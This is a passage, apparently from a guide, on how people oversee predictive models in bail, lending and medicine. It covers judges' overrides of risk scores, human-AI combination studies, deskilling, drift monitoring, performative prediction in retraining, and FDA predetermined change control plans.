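To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Total use of jail and prison for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. These results don't directly refute the simulation, which concerned bail rather than sentencing.

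Age explains part of the shortfall. Young people reoffend more often, so they receive higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Many apparent prediction errors may therefore come from judges pursuing a different goal. A bank could likewise mistake its officers' decisions for prediction errors if they approved some risky loans to keep long-standing customers.

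Virginia used the scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may protect a judge from political blame if someone reoffends after a lenient sentence.

Stevenson's 2018 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, as described by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk scores became mandatory. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. A trial lasting only a few months would have overstated the tool's lasting effect.

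The recommendation also affects decisions independently of the prediction. Albright studied a period in Kentucky when the predictions given to judges stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed, and found that the new recommendations changed bail decisions. Loan officers might likewise respond differently to "23%" than to "23%, suggest refusal".

These studies don't show whether individual overrides were mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) tested this in a large US city where judges may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

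A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about who is risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. They estimated the missing outcomes of detained defendants by comparing judges who received similar cases.

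On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The roughly 10% who beat the algorithm had similar years of experience to their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on facts the algorithm didn't use, such as drug problems and the ability to pay bail.

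The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Information that the model lacks can therefore improve a decision or add noise to it, depending on who uses it.

### When people and models do better together

A person using a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

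The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people were more accurate, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
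| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This could also explain the difference between the strongest judges and the rest.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. Results were better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but other differences between the studies may explain this. The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are more relevant to the bank.

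*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial that fits the same pattern. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either case.

Several experiments have measured the harm from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The drop was 9.6 points among students, which suggests that people with less experience have more trouble rejecting bad advice.

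*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the experiment measured whether AI advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the advice corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 correct ones. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger, but it didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often.

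The rate of harm also depends on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of them, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so harm occurred in 10% of the readings where pathologists needed to reject its answer. The 0.2% is low mostly because the model was rarely wrong, and it could rise quickly if the model got worse.

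*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated real loan applications with an algorithm's help and outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the gains came from a few well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted each other. Showing those reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. The corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing defaults.

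*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, of a Chinese small-business lender, but its results are harder to interpret. It examined 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers, who interviewed each applicant after seeing an AI recommendation. The estimated average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan estimated under the AI's. But the officers also approved credit lines 27% larger on average, and the paper attributes most of the difference in profit to loan size. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms, so it is weak evidence that officers were better at recognising good borrowers.

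Officers' effect on estimated profit varied between loans and was negative on about 43% of them. They added more value when they recorded information the AI lacked, such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked during peak hours.

Costello, Down and Mehta provide stronger evidence about discretion itself, because they randomly assigned it among 428 lenders who used a machine-generated credit score. Chen and colleagues report that giving lenders more freedom to depart from the score led to a greater reduction in credit risk on average, especially for private clients without social media accounts. These lenders were businesses that let customers pay later for goods, so the result may not apply to bank loans.

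A more accurate model can also make people pay less attention. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. A bank that improves its model should test its officers again, because they may catch fewer of the remaining errors.

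### Whether people lose their skills

Staff who rely on a model for years may become worse at catching its errors. The two most direct studies concern colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths (polyps) on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have lost skill by relying on AI, but the drop might also reflect a change in patients or ordinary variation over time.

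*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
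| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age. The inexperienced doctors' rate of 36.3% therefore isn't good evidence that they learned from the software.

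Both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill, since their confidence intervals overlap. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the adjusted odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use the software, and neither lasted long enough to show what happens to people who train with it from the start.

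### Whether human review is a safeguard

Many policies allow an organisation to use an imperfect model as long as a person makes or reviews the final decision. Green reviewed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and argues that they rely on an ability most people don't have. He cites evidence that people struggle to judge whether a prediction is accurate, that they often override correct advice, and that automation bias persists even after people receive training. Explanations of a model's output can also increase trust in wrong recommendations.

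Human review does not always correct a model's errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. In a hospital programme that used cost as a label for health need, doctors' choices barely offset the model's bias.

Green also objects that these policies, by promising human review, can reassure the public that a flawed model is safe and shift blame from the managers who chose the model to staff who had little power over it. This objection would still apply if reviewers caught some errors, because managers might use those catches to excuse a model they should have repaired.

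De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a different lesson from Allegheny County, where workers who were free to disagree with the model limited the damage from a software fault. Any model can have such a fault, and full automation would have acted on every wrong score. The performance of the best 10% of judges, like the lending experiments, is further evidence that some people have information the model lacks and use it well.

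The disagreement narrows once we separate the errors reviewers can see from those they can't. Anyone who compares an income of zero with a payslip for $3,000 can see the mistake. But if the model gives every self-employed applicant a risk of 15% when the true risk is 25%, no single file looks wrong, and even a perfect interview may not reveal the difference. Reviewers are also unlikely to notice a faulty label if their own records use it. The bank has to find these last two faults by comparing groups of applicants with their outcomes or with independent evidence.

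Human review is therefore most useful when reviewers have relevant information that the model lacks, are reasonably accurate without the model's help, and have the time and freedom to override it in selected cases. Green's criticism is strongest when reviewers see only the model's inputs, are less accurate than the model, or must process cases too quickly to investigate them. Allegheny's workers met the conditions for useful review better than many reviewers do, yet they investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory.

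Incentives can undermine review even when reviewers have access to the information they need. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers overrode the AI more often when explanations showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. At the Chinese lender, a policy of explicitly judging officers on loan quality made their extra information more valuable and reduced the harm from conflicts of interest. The policy also seems to have worsened the effects of fatigue and distrust of the AI.

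The bank can test its reviewers before relying on them. It could give officers 200 past applications in a practice session, secretly replace 40 of the scores with wrong ones, and count how many wrong scores the officers correct and how many correct scores they override. If they correct 24 of the 40 but wrongly override 32 of the other 160, there are eight more errors after their review than before it. The bank should include subtle faults as well as absurd ones, since officers who catch every missing income figure may still miss a score that is ten points too low. Officers tend to be more alert in a test than when they have a full queue, so the bank should treat the result as an upper estimate of what they will catch at work.

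## Monitoring the model and deciding when to retrain it

The bank has to search its records for errors that can't be seen in any single application. It has to keep searching even after the model has passed every test, because the bank's applicants, its software and the economy continue to change.

### From the log to a response

For each application, the bank should store the inputs the model received, the score, the model's version, the officer's decision, the terms of any loan and, later, the outcome. Leest and colleagues also use records of how the software produced each input: whether a lookup succeeded, how old the stored data were, and which version of a calculation ran. Without these records, an engineer who sees three times as many self-employed applicants can't tell whether the increase comes from new customers or a broken lookup.

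Analysts then compare recent inputs, scores and errors with a baseline, look for the cause of any difference, and choose a response.

| What the investigation finds | In the loan example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the data feed | The employer lookup fails for half of applicants | Repair the feed and rescore the people it affected |
| A good ranking at the wrong level | 60 borrowers defaulted where the scores predicted 40 | Recalibrate the scores |
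| A changed link between features and outcome | Self-employed builders default far more often than before | Retrain on recent loans, perhaps with a new feature |
| Failure in one group | The model has never seen people who deliver food for an app | Restrict the model, and send that group to officers without a score |
| Errors that cost more than the model saves | Flagged applicants default no more often than others | Withdraw the model and return to the simple scoring formula |

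The bank can restrict or withdraw the model on its own, but it usually needs the vendor to recalibrate or retrain it. The bank may therefore have to restrict the model while it waits for the vendor to fix it.

Analysts should rule out a broken feed before anyone retrains the model. Suppose 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, with default rates of 4% and 9%. If the lookup fault records half of the salaried applicants as self-employed, the default rate in the recorded "self-employed" group becomes (40 × 4% + 20 × 9%) / 60 = 5.7%. A model retrained on those rows will predict that rate for self-employed applicants. Once an engineer repairs the lookup, the model will underestimate their risk by more than a third.

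Recalibration needs fewer outcomes than retraining because it changes only one or two numbers. Even so, 60 defaults are a small sample, so the true ratio of actual to predicted defaults could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.9.

The Federal Reserve's guidance lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as options when a model departs meaningfully from expectations. It also mentions overlays, which are corrections a bank applies to the model's output. The guidance leaves each bank to decide how large a departure counts as meaningful. The bank should set that threshold before it sees the monitoring figures, for the same reason it wrote down its grounds for rejecting the model before the purchase trial.

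There is little evidence about which monitoring methods work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers and practitioners' documents, and 78 of them presented a method or tool. Forty-five of those gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. The tools mostly automate collecting data and sending alerts, while people still do much of the setup, investigation and response. None of the 94 sources covered a whole system, from data preparation to the effect on the business.

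### Why input alarms mislead

Input alarms are popular because they don't need outcomes. A typical alarm compares today's values of a feature with its values in the training data and goes off if a statistical test finds a difference. At the 5% level, the test gives a false alarm on 5% of days when nothing has changed. With 50 features, the bank gets an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms on such a day. If the features vary independently, 92% of such days have at least one false alarm. Testing at the 0.1% level cuts the average to one false alarm every 20 days, but the tests miss more real changes.

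Some real changes are also too small to matter. Suppose the self-employed share rises from 20% to 21% in a month with 10,000 applications. The increase is 2.5 standard errors, so the alarm goes off. But if the model misclassifies 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed applicants, its overall error rate rises only from 8% to 8.15%.

Lenders often measure the size of a change instead, with the population stability index. For each group, they multiply the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then add up the results:

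index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is 0.0006 if the self-employed share rises from 20% to 21%, and 0.72 if it rises to 60%. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The index doesn't measure harm, because a feature can change greatly even if the model hardly uses it. Leest and colleagues note that engineers rely on such measures even though the measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

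Input alarms also miss changes like the building slump, in which more borrowers defaulted but the applications looked the same. Naveed and colleagues found that input changes were among the most commonly monitored properties, but they found monitoring of changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes in only two of their sources.

Watching the scores is a reasonable compromise. The bank then has one main series to follow instead of 50, and a feature affects it only as far as the model uses that feature. A jump in the share of flagged applicants is worth investigating, though the model may be responding correctly to riskier applicants. The individual input alarms are most useful for finding faults in the data feed, such as a sudden rise in blank incomes, whose cause an engineer can check the same day.

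### Waiting for outcomes

To learn whether the model's error has risen, the bank needs outcomes. The number it needs depends on the size of the rise. For a rise from 8% to 14%,

n = [(1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.84 × √(0.14 × 0.86)) / (0.14 − 0.08)]² ≈ 190 cases.

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% would take about 1,540 cases. These figures are for a single test. A bank that runs a separate test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes, so it should set a lower chance of a false alarm for each test.

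A bank that makes 100 loans a month collects 190 cases in about two months, but it must wait a year for each outcome. If the error jumps in January, the bank will probably notice around March of the following year, after making about 1,400 loans with the worse model. The outcomes also cover only approved applicants. Other organisations wait for outcomes too. Leest and colleagues mention fraud, which a company may confirm only after a customer disputes a payment, and cancelled subscriptions, which may become clear only after a period of inactivity.

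The bank could shorten the wait by using an earlier label, such as whether a borrower is 30 days behind after three months. This would give it a warning nine months sooner. It should use old loans to check how well early arrears predicted default within the year. That relationship can also change: if the bank lets borrowers skip payments during a recession, early arrears may fall while the risk of default rises.

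### Estimating error without labels

If the model is calibrated, analysts can estimate its current error from the scores alone. Approving an applicant with a 9% risk has a 9% chance of being a mistake, while flagging one with a 30% risk has a 70% chance of being a mistake. The average of these chances over all applicants is the expected error.

With 80% salaried applicants at 4% risk and 20% self-employed applicants at 9%, the model flags nobody at the bank's 20% threshold, and the estimated error is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. If the self-employed share rises to 60%, the estimate rises to 7%, which is correct as long as the risk within each group hasn't changed. In the building slump, with the original mix of applicants, the risk for the self-employed rises to 34%, so the actual error is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10%. The estimate stays at 5% because it is calculated from scores that are now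 wrong, and importance weighting fails in the slump too.

A few true labels can correct the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) explains that methods without any labels can guarantee their rate of false alarms only by assuming something about the model's calibration. It proposes predicting the missing labels for most cases and using a small labelled sample to remove the bias:

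estimated error = average predicted error on all cases + average (true error − predicted error) on the labelled cases

Suppose a model's scores imply an error rate of 6% for 5,000 recent patients at a hospital. Doctors review the records of 200 of these patients, chosen at random, and find that the model was wrong for 11% of them, while its scores had implied 7%. The corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 6 + (11 − 7) = 10%. In the paper's case studies, the method detected changes in error more accurately and sooner than existing methods that used only true labels or no true labels.

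The bank would gain less from this than the hospital would. However much it spends, it can't learn the one-year outcome of a loan it made last month, so its newest labels describe people who applied at least a year ago. If a slump began six months ago, the error rate measured on those labels would still match the old one.

### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

A model's behaviour can change suddenly, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

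In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week starting three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week starting three weeks after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
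| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row would have happened even if the model was working properly, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if every patient who would have caused an alert had stayed, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, an increase of 43%.

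The study didn't measure accuracy, so it shows that the burden on nurses grew but not that the model got worse. Many of the additional alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. Those alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis and these patients often had a viral infection. Michigan had a good reason to act before anyone knew whether the model had gotten worse, because its nurses had limited time. The bank likewise needs someone with the authority to switch off its model on the same day.

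A gradual decline in a model's performance is harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a model that predicts sepsis in intensive care, trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have among patients from 2008 to 2010. A training method that also used 1,500 unlabelled recent cases missed about as many sepsis cases as ordinary training on data from 2008 to 2016. A decline of this size over roughly nine years would be easy to overlook from month to month, but a hospital with thousands of intensive-care patients would notice the extra false alarms.

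### How using a model changes its data

Retraining on recent cases may not fix an outdated model, because once staff act on the model's predictions, those cases reflect the staff's actions as well as the patients' or borrowers' own risk.

Suppose 1,000 patients a year show a certain warning sign, and 300 of them would get seriously worse without early treatment. The model puts their risk at 30% and raises an alert, staff treat them early, and only 100 get worse. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, in which patients with the sign had a risk of 10%. This is below the hospital's alert threshold of 20%, so the new model raises no alert and 300 patients get worse the next year. Retraining on those records brings the alerts back. Each model fits the records it was trained on but mispredicts the following year, because its alerts change which patients are treated early.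 The hospital model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk had also learned from records of patients whose treatment had lowered their risk.

A model's alerts can also change its inputs. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* notes that live alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, and that those orders may have affected the model's score.

In lending, a high risk score can cause the default it predicts by raising the borrower's interest rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions "performative" because they influence the outcome they aim to predict. Applicants may also adjust their features, for example by closing unused credit cards to get a lower risk score, even though this may not change their chance of repaying.

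### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues ask whether a model that keeps changing its own data ever stops needing to be retrained. Let θ stand for the numbers inside the model, and D(θ) for the mix of cases and outcomes that arises when people use it. Each round of retraining chooses

next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(last θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

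ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when θ changes by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from its best value. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when θ or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the model converges quickly when people react only weakly to it.

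Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions is missing. The hospital's 20% threshold breaks the limit on sensitivity, because a tiny change in the score can switch the alert off and triple the number of patients who get worse.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simpler case in which the outcome is a fixed signal plus some multiple of the last prediction. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients on a ward would fall if staff took no precautions, and that each predicted fall leads to precautions that prevent half a fall. The number of falls is then 10 − 0.5 × the prediction, and a model retrained on those falls follows the rule

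next prediction = 10 − 0.5 × last prediction.

| Round | Prediction | Falls that follow | Distance of the prediction from 6.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 0.42 |

The distance between the prediction and about 6.67, the only number that satisfies *x* = 10 − 0.5*x*, halves each round. The predictions converge only if the multiplier on *x*, here −0.5, is strictly between −1 and 1. If each predicted fall prevented a whole fall, the multiplier would be −1 and the predictions would alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

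Hardt shows that penalizing large predictions can make retraining converge even when the feedback is strong. A penalty of strength δ divides the right-hand side of the rule by 1 + δ, so retraining converges if the multiplier's size is below 1 + δ. With a multiplier of −1 and δ = 1, the rule becomes (10 − last prediction) / 2, and the prediction settles at 3.33. But then 6.67 patients fall, twice the prediction. Hardt gives a formula for correcting this distortion. Here it multiplies the prediction by 1.5 to get 5, and if the ward uses that prediction, 5 patients fall.

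The hospital may not need to wait for convergence. The first three predictions on the ward were 10, 5 and 7.5, so they fell by 5 and then rose by 2.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives the multiplier, −0.5, and the signal is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If more frail patients arrived, the hospital would mistake their falls for an effect of the model. Perdomo and colleagues' result also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would not hold if a recession began.

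### Why a stable model need not be a good one

The ward's model is accurate when it predicts 6.67 falls, so retraining doesn't change it. If the hospital had kept the first model, which predicted 10 falls, staff would have taken more precautions and only 5 patients would have fallen. The prediction would have been twice the actual number. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would therefore replace the first model, even though fewer patients would fall if it were kept.

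Feedback can also push in the other direction. Suppose 4% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted default risk raises their interest rate enough to add 0.6 points to their default rate. Repeated retraining gives predictions of 4%, 6.4%, 7.8% and 8.7%, approaching 10%. At 10% the model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but the higher interest rate causes more than half of the defaults.

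Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data it produces. In one of their examples, a prediction slightly shifts the odds of a biased coin. If a feature of the coin moves the chance of heads by 20 points either way and the feedback strength is 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% for coins with the favourable feature, and the true chance is 75%. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the true chance is 77%. Although it is miscalibrated, its average loss is slightly lower because its more extreme predictions make the coins easier to predict. The two models are close together when feedback is weak and the loss is sufficiently curved and well behaved.

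Even "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. A lender could reduce that error by making risky borrowers certain to default, which would harm them. The bank should therefore also track the outcomes it wants the model to improve, such as how many borrowers default and how many good applicants it refuses.

### Learning what would have happened without the model

The retrained hospital model failed because its data no longer showed what happens to untreated patients. Several methods can recover this information, and each places demands on the people involved.

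| Remedy | What the hospital does | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back cases | Hides the alert for a random few patients | Few cases, so imprecise estimates | Patients who may get treatment later |
| Recorded interventions | Logs what staff did after each alert, and when | Staff may act on facts that the records omit | Staff, who have more to enter; patients, if the estimates are wrong |
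| Causal target | Predicts the outcome with and without treatment | Needs random variation or strong assumptions | High-risk patients whom treatment is unlikely to help |

Held-back cases give the most trustworthy answer. If the hospital hides the alert for 50 of the 1,000 patients with the warning sign, about 15 of them will get worse, compared with about 5 if the alert were shown. That is enough to show that the sign still indicates danger, although chance could move the 30% estimate by about 13 points either way. But about ten patients will become seriously ill who would otherwise have avoided it, which is very hard to defend once the hospital knows that the alert works.

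Hiding alerts for some patients is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. Wong, Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no one had shown sepsis warning systems to reliably improve patients' outcomes. In that situation, a hospital could introduce the alert ward by ward in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it and the later wards serve as the comparison. It could also hide alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who have less to lose, but it would then learn nothing about the sickest patients. The bank could similarly approve some flagged applicants at random, and would bear most of the cost itself.

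The hospital should record interventions in any case, since doing so withholds care from no one. But comparing treated with untreated patients as if they were alike can mislead, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose 30% of 1,000 flagged patients would get worse without treatment, and doctors treat 800 but leave 200 who look well to them. If 24 of those 200 get worse, the records suggest an untreated risk of only 12%. Analysts can adjust for what the doctors wrote down, but not for unrecorded impressions of how a patient looked.

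With a causal target, the model estimates how an action would change the outcome. One patient might have a 30% risk without treatment and 10% with it, and another might have 60% and 55%. An ordinary risk model ranks the second patient higher, while a model of benefit ranks the first higher. A hospital short of nurses might prevent more harm by using the model of benefit, but it would give lower priority to the patient in greater danger. Choosing between the models is a decision for doctors and the public more than for data scientists. The bank faces a milder form of this choice when it estimates how likely an applicant is to default at each interest rate.

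### Deciding when to retrain

These effects are a reason not to retrain automatically on a fixed schedule. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) explains that each new release shifts the data, so a team that releases updates too often may keep reacting to changes it caused, while a team that never releases one can't reach a stable model.

The loan model's one-year label also limits the benefit of frequent retraining. A model retrained today can only use data from people who applied at least a year ago, so monthly retraining adds only one more month of these applicants each time. Retraining once a year, or after the bank finds a lasting change in who defaults, is probably enough. If the bank already knows that the overall default rate has risen, recalibrating is quicker than retraining.

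The vendor should test the retrained model and the current one on the same recent loans that were not used for retraining. The bank should compare their results by subgroup and count how many applicants would get a different recommendation. An update that lowers the error by half a point but reverses the recommendation for 60 of every 1,000 applicants may not be worth the disruption. If the bank adopts the update, it should keep the old version ready to restore.

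### Change plans approved in advance

Medical regulators face a related problem because they usually approve one version of a product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires another submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency proposed in 2019 that manufacturers could submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

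The agency's current advice, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. An imagined sepsis model might fill them in like this:

| Part of the plan | For the sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Refit the model every six months on the hospital's own patients, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Method for making and testing them | Test on the latest three months, and release the update only if it catches at least 60% of cases and at least 20% of its alerts are correct |
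| Assessment of their impact | The update may do worse for small groups, so check each group and keep the old version available |

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, explains the limits of these plans. Changes must stay within the device's original purpose, so the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to turn a sepsis model into one that predicts heart attacks. The plan needs numerical criteria for success and a mechanism that stops any update that fails them. It should assess the changes both individually and together, since several harmless updates might combine to cause harm. The manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation to revise the plan itself, although some countries may allow minor revisions without one.

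Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan, and that 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity. Some manufacturers without a plan may not intend to change their models, so the 5.4% doesn't show how many devices would benefit from one.

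The rules are still developing. The FDA's guidance on the plans is final but not binding. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025, and finishing it is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release.

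A bank could write a similar plan into its contract with a vendor. For either product, the test cases should be chosen as carefully as the pass mark. If a sepsis alert has been preventing serious illness, a retrained model that doesn't use the warning sign could pass every numerical test on last year's patients. The plan should therefore require a test on cases that the alert didn't influence, such as patients whose alerts were withheld or records from before the hospital switched it on.

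## Pretrained and remotely updated models

So far in the loan example, the vendor has fitted its model only to loan records. It could instead start from a model that another firm has trained for general purposes, such as a large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text. This general training is called pretraining, and the firm that does it is the base-model firm. The vendor becomes an integrator, which builds lending software around the model. The bank is still the deployer and the loan officers are still the users, but the bank takes over some of the builder's work, because its own past loans now serve as the model's examples of borrowers who defaulted.

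| Arrangement | Base-model firm chooses | Integrator chooses | Deployer chooses | User chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | Pretraining data, parameters, when to update them | Wording of the prompt, how a loan becomes text | Example loans, their labels, threshold | Notes typed into the prompt, final decision |
| Fine-tuning | Starting parameters, settings that customers may change | Training settings, which candidate to keep | Training loans, label, when to repeat the process | Final decision |
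| Pretrained model for tables | Pretraining tables, parameters | Which columns to use and how to prepare them | Example loans, label, recalibration, threshold | Final decision |
| Learning in use | Starting parameters | Rule for adding new cases | Which outcomes to feed back, when to freeze the system | Corrections that become new examples, final decision |

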